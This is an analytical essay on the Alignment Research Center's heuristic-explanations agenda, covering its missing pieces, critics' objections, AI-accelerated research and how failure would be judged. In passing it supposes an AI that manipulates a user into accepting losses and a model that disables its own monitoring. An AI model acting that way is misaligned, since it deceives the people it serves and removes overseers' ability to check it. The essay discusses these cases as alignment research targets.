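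ARC has also been too optimistic about its own speed. It hoped to be close to solving ELK, or at least understanding it, by the end of 2022, but it still has no working method. Christiano once expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour happens for the reason an explanation gives, but ARC still cannot do this.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, and the matching sampling principle is only about accuracy on average. Outsiders sometimes expect more from the agenda. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, success should allow alignment methods that are "both human-legible and worst-case certified".

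### The five missing pieces

In June 2026, Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, listed the parts the plan needs, which are at very different stages: estimators for many kinds of computation, tools that turn structure into advice, a way to handle real-world data, something to align a model to, and, optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

The estimators are the furthest along, and outsiders can help with them. Winer would ask one academic to extend the work on random networks to transformers, another to study Turing machines (an idealised model of any computer), and a third to work on a problem in condensed matter physics. He wrote that ARC still learns new and important lessons from each new architecture. That is encouraging, but it also means ARC doesn't yet have a general method that would make new architectures routine.

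Finding structure is one of the oldest parts of the agenda and the least settled part that ARC is actively working on. ARC doesn't have a complete list of the kinds of structure a network can have, a good way to write them all down, or a full account of what an estimator should do once someone points out a structure.

Work on real data has barely started, although Winer thinks the problem has become a series of definite technical questions. ARC can't yet hand these questions to outsiders because they require too much background, but he thinks some preparation would make this possible.

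The target has had the least attention. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that takes a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and gives them scores for how good they are. The function can be slow and impractical, but it has to be precise, and people have tried for centuries to write down morality as a short list of rules without success. Current proposals therefore put off the hard judgments in one of two ways:

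- **Corrigibility**, in Winer's sense, means that the AI defers to what the user will decide later.
- **Indirect normativity** means that the AI defers to its own guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want.

Winer prefers a modest version of indirect normativity. The AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world according to their current preferences, and leave questions they can't yet answer to their future selves. But an AI can influence what those future selves think. One that manages someone's savings could earn approval by investing well, or by persuading the owner that losses were unavoidable. Training would have to rely on judgments that the AI's actions can't sway, and Winer regards this as a real technical problem.

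He suspects ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either kind of target. But nobody at ARC has worked out how, and he wrote that ARC won't be able to test such techniques "for years". Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to make progress, and he hoped to become one of them.

The deadline is harder to meet because the pieces of the work depend on one another. Suppose ARC needs three years to explain trained networks, one more to handle real data and another to test a target. That total of five years could shrink if researchers prepared the later pieces early, but ARC has left them mostly untouched. Mechanistic anomaly detection might have made the target less important, but ARC has put that on hold too.

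### What a model's weights leave undecided

The reader of *Returning to ARC* who doubted that explaining a network could show whether it is aligned gave the example of judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted. That requires knowing why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, even if their reasoning is the same.

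Someone can simplify an account of a network in endless ways, depending on which differences they choose to ignore. One simplification might keep only what predicts the output, and another only what separates two styles of behaviour. The reader argued that nothing in the weights determines which simplification matters to people.

The reader accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrow properties, such as whether a system hid information, read data it shouldn't have, or did something irreversible without asking. But people would still have to decide which properties to check.

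Another reader suggested that ARC might solve inner alignment (getting a model to pursue the goal its developers specified) but not outer alignment (specifying the right goal). A third reader described a related problem with a small detector they had trained to tell true mathematical implications from false ones. It did well on problems written in one template, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the same content appeared in another. A mechanism that seems to detect a diamond might likewise respond to descriptions of diamonds, or to the habits of whoever labelled the data.

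Christiano proposed taking the questions in order of difficulty. After its current work on computations, ARC would move to things people can observe and define fairly easily, and finally to hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really there.

The objection seems right, and Christiano hardly disputes it. ARC's tools would estimate how often something happens, and someone else would have to decide what to count. But preventing the worst outcomes may require a much narrower target than serving people's intentions. Developers could ask how often a model would disable its own monitoring without a theory of what its users want.

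The narrow target is weaker against harm that builds up slowly through harmless-looking steps. One commenter asked whether the whole agenda depends on someone being able to tell which short-term behaviour leads to a catastrophe later. For this kind of harm it does, and nobody has shown how to make that judgement.

### Whether there is enough time

Matolcsi worried mainly about how far ARC had to go. He thought some parts of the plan might be impossible, but he said more often that ARC's goal was extremely ambitious, that ARC had close to nothing so far, and that nobody knew specifically what the thing it was trying to build should look like.

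Matolcsi wrote this in 2025, before ARC's results on random networks. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers to most of Matolcsi's questions had become "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", which he thought was good news whether ARC was going to succeed or fail. Matolcsi thanked him but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage, so his estimate of about 0% doesn't take account of the newer work.

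Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with a background in mathematics, made a different criticism in an exchange with Hilton. He thought heuristic arguments were a useful subject, but he saw no results that justified ARC putting them at the root of a diagram that ended in solving alignment. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's belief that ideas based on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules, will describe all of physics.

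Vaintrob expected real networks to have special features, as real physical systems do, and thought a good theory would grow out of studying them. In his account of the history of physics, researchers first noticed that some quite different systems behaved alike, and the powerful mathematics came afterwards. He wanted ARC to try its ideas on questions like which independence assumption would let an estimator recognise the random texture of a cat's fur. He would have liked a less ambitious, more collaborative programme that helped other interpretability researchers test their assumptions.

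Hilton called this probably the best critique ARC had received since it began working on heuristic explanations, and he didn't claim to have fully answered it. He ranked ARC's commitments from loose to specific. He was comfortable defending the loosest, which was to seek a mathematical notion of explanation rather than stories that people find convincing. He thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific one. He also admitted that ARC was in the "rather unfortunate position" of resembling Wolfram to many outsiders, and said it had to balance persuading sceptics against acting on its convictions.

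They also disagreed about what counts as progress. Hilton had pointed out that mechanistic interpretability had done little to beat simple baselines on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was the wrong test for a young science. He wrote that by that standard Darwin would have got no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops.

Vaintrob's standard suits a science that has decades to mature. With a deadline a few years away, Hilton's is more relevant, and it applies to ARC as well. ARC has since adopted sampling as a baseline and beaten it on wide random networks. This has made ARC's work easier for outsiders to judge, as Vaintrob wanted. But the work has also moved further from real networks, since ARC's best results concern random weights and normally distributed inputs.

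To a mathematician who considered joining the field in 2026, the mathematics of the estimators seemed genuine, well defined and open. But the mathematician couldn't see how ARC would produce a guarantee for a leading AI system within the few years that probably remain, and advised anyone who wanted a solution that soon to bet on something else. The mathematician had applied to a training programme to work with ARC and been turned down in the second round, but had mostly formed this view before then.

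Hilton doesn't claim that the work is close to done. He said the objections that worried him most were false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection, small estimates that get lost in the noise, and the "whole minefield" of facts learned from data. He basically agreed that even a formal framework for explaining networks was a daunting goal. He proposed that ARC find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

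### What might come of it anyway

Hilton thought such a framework would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. Matolcsi asked him to name a use that didn't require solving the problem of facts learned from data. After talking to colleagues, Hilton suggested estimating the rate of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. He didn't find this especially compelling, because the model would still have learned from real data and few real dangers have formal definitions.

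Matolcsi thought ARC might accidentally produce a technique like the sparse autoencoder, which came out of broader interpretability research and splits a network's activity into many separate features. He argued that if this was all ARC produced, people should judge it by the standards they apply to other interpretability groups, most of which never had a plan for solving alignment. Vaintrob expected ARC's ideas to help other researchers measure how robust their own explanations were.

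The most achievable benefit may be the one ARC described to contestants in its competition on random networks. A reliable way to analyse random networks would let researchers explain the messy parts of trained networks and concentrate on what training adds. ARC argued that studies of trained networks often get partway and then conclude that "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens", so nobody can tell whether the important part is in the mess.

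This would only require ARC to finish what Hilton calls the base case. But a contestant expected what is left over in trained networks to have more structure than simple random noise, and an adversary could exploit that structure. If so, a method for random networks would remove less of that remainder than ARC hopes.

### Work that AI can speed up

AI could change ARC's schedule more than any of these choices. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof. An internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture closely related to one ARC's researchers had been pursuing for months. But AI is speeding up AI research too. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October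 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. ARC may therefore finish its work sooner but also have less time to do it.

ARC's researchers already use AI extensively. In August 2026, Christiano advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC was automating its work as quickly as possible.

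In the contest's warm-up round, the best entries combined versions of ARC's third-order algorithm with small trained networks that adjusted its estimates, and contestants seem to have produced many of these entries with the help of language models. ARC then told contestants that it welcomed AI-written code if people could decipher it, but was less interested in opaque code that a model had tuned for a better score. It asked them to label any model-written explanation they hadn't checked, and warned that its judges might stop reading entries that made dubious claims.

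For Phase 2, AIcrowd cut the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to 10 and added automated checks. AI agents and then people reviewed anything the checks flagged. When AI can generate experiments with little effort, there are too few people to work out what the results mean. One Phase 1 contestant published a list of 69 research directions that had led nowhere, and recalled that OpenAI's Sol model hadn't come up with any significant improvements by itself.

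This fits a forecast in Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). Africa argued that AI was rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, while people still had to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones mattered. He expected this to remain true for at least 18 months, until about September 2027. Much of what ARC lacks depends on this human work, including a definition of "mechanistic", a precise version of MAD and a target for alignment.

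Whether AI could help ARC finish in time depends partly on how much of the remaining work is conceptual. Suppose ARC has ten years of work left at its old speed, and half of it is conceptual work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes the other half, the formal work, four times faster, the whole takes 6.25 years. If AI companies meanwhile move twice as fast, a deadline that was ten years away arrives in five. Even if AI did the formal work instantly, ARC would finish just as the deadline arrived. But if only a tenth of the work were conceptual, the same fourfold speed-up of the rest would let ARC finish in 3.25 years.

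A purely formal replacement for the word "mechanistic" would have turned much of ARC's work into the kind of work AI does well. AI companies have an advantage here because much of their research already aims at numbers a computer can check, such as a lower training loss.

But the deadline also depends on AI's conceptual ability, because AI isn't broadly superhuman as long as people still have to choose the right questions. There may be a period in which AI can prove almost any theorem ARC states but can't yet decide which theorems are worth stating. ARC would be most productive then, and its chances of success depend heavily on how long that period lasts.

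### How ARC would know

Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Counting from August 2026, that period would end between February and August 2027. He gave no figure for "significant".

He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. If ARC would have a 50% chance of discovering by August 2027 that its project was doomed, and hasn't done so by then, the chance of success should rise to about 18%. If the chance of discovering this is only 25%, it should rise to about 13%. Getting through the year would therefore be mildly good news at most. It would be stronger evidence only if ARC were running tests that a failing project would almost certainly fail.

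Explaining the AlgZoo models would be such a test, and Christiano calls it a huge milestone. He told a reader that ARC means something fairly precise by "explain", so it is obvious that the job isn't finished.

In another exchange, Christiano described a harder test, which was to explain a small network that chess programs use to score positions. ARC would first need a mechanistic way to predict who wins from a given position when both sides play random moves, and its predictions would have to be more accurate than those from playing out sample games. He thought this was probably very tractable, with an algorithm no more complicated than the rules of chess. ARC would then have to work out from the network's weights why its scores correlate with who wins. He guessed that success would put ARC about halfway to explaining a language model.

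Christiano also said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. This is a strict condition. Suppose the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the compute needed for explaining grows as that number to the power 1.1. A method that needs as much compute as training for the 432-parameter network would need nearly nine times as much as training for a network with a trillion parameters. With a power of 1.5, it would need about 48,000 times as much.

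Researchers could start checking this on small networks. The AlgZoo models range from 8 to 1,408 parameters. Over that range, a power of 1.1 would increase the compute needed for explaining, relative to training, by about 70%, and a power of 1.5 would increase it to 13 times as much. Nobody can measure this yet, because ARC doesn't have an automatic method to time.

ARC told contestants that it thinks good enough algorithms for random networks probably exist and that few people have looked for them. If they don't exist, it wants to learn this sooner "and give up on the project". The contest provides some evidence. Methods like ARC's led the warm-up round, but variations on sampling tended to do best on the deeper networks of Phase 1. If sampling still does best on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2, doubts about ARC's approach will grow. If mechanistic methods win, ARC will still have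 to explain why they fail on deeper networks.

Christiano has also made a bolder conjecture, that on every problem mechanistic estimates gain accuracy faster than the best empirical method does. The OpenAI model's counterexample makes this harder to believe, since on some problems the advantage can be at most very slight. Christiano cares most about questions that sampling can't feasibly answer, such as how a model will behave in new situations, and he expects a much larger advantage on those.

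These conditions make ARC easier to hold to account than most research groups, but they still leave it a lot of freedom in deciding whether the project has failed. Christiano set no date for explaining the AlgZoo models. ARC could also abandon a method that scales badly and look for another without giving up on the project. ARC itself would judge whether it had failed, and its staff have a stake in the answer.

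So far there is little to judge. ARC's blog index lists five posts from January to June 2026, the last of them Winer's, and nothing newer had appeared by 12 November. The researchers also publish elsewhere, and Christiano has promised to write more, so the gap doesn't show that the work has slowed.

AIcrowd originally planned to close Phase 2 of the contest on 19 September and announce results on 1 October, but later moved these dates to 17 October and 15 November. New staff will also take time to make a difference, since ARC usually asks candidates to spend ten weeks as visiting researchers before offering them a full-time job. A reader reported that in September Christiano had joined a safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, in addition to working one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

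By mid-November, ARC hadn't announced that it had explained the AlgZoo models, which suggests that it hadn't done so. It is trying to hire people and win over sceptics, so it would have had good reason to announce a success. It hadn't announced that the project had failed either.

The clearest result to look for by August 2027 is an algorithm that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. The algorithm would also have to work on networks trained for other tasks without a person studying each one first.
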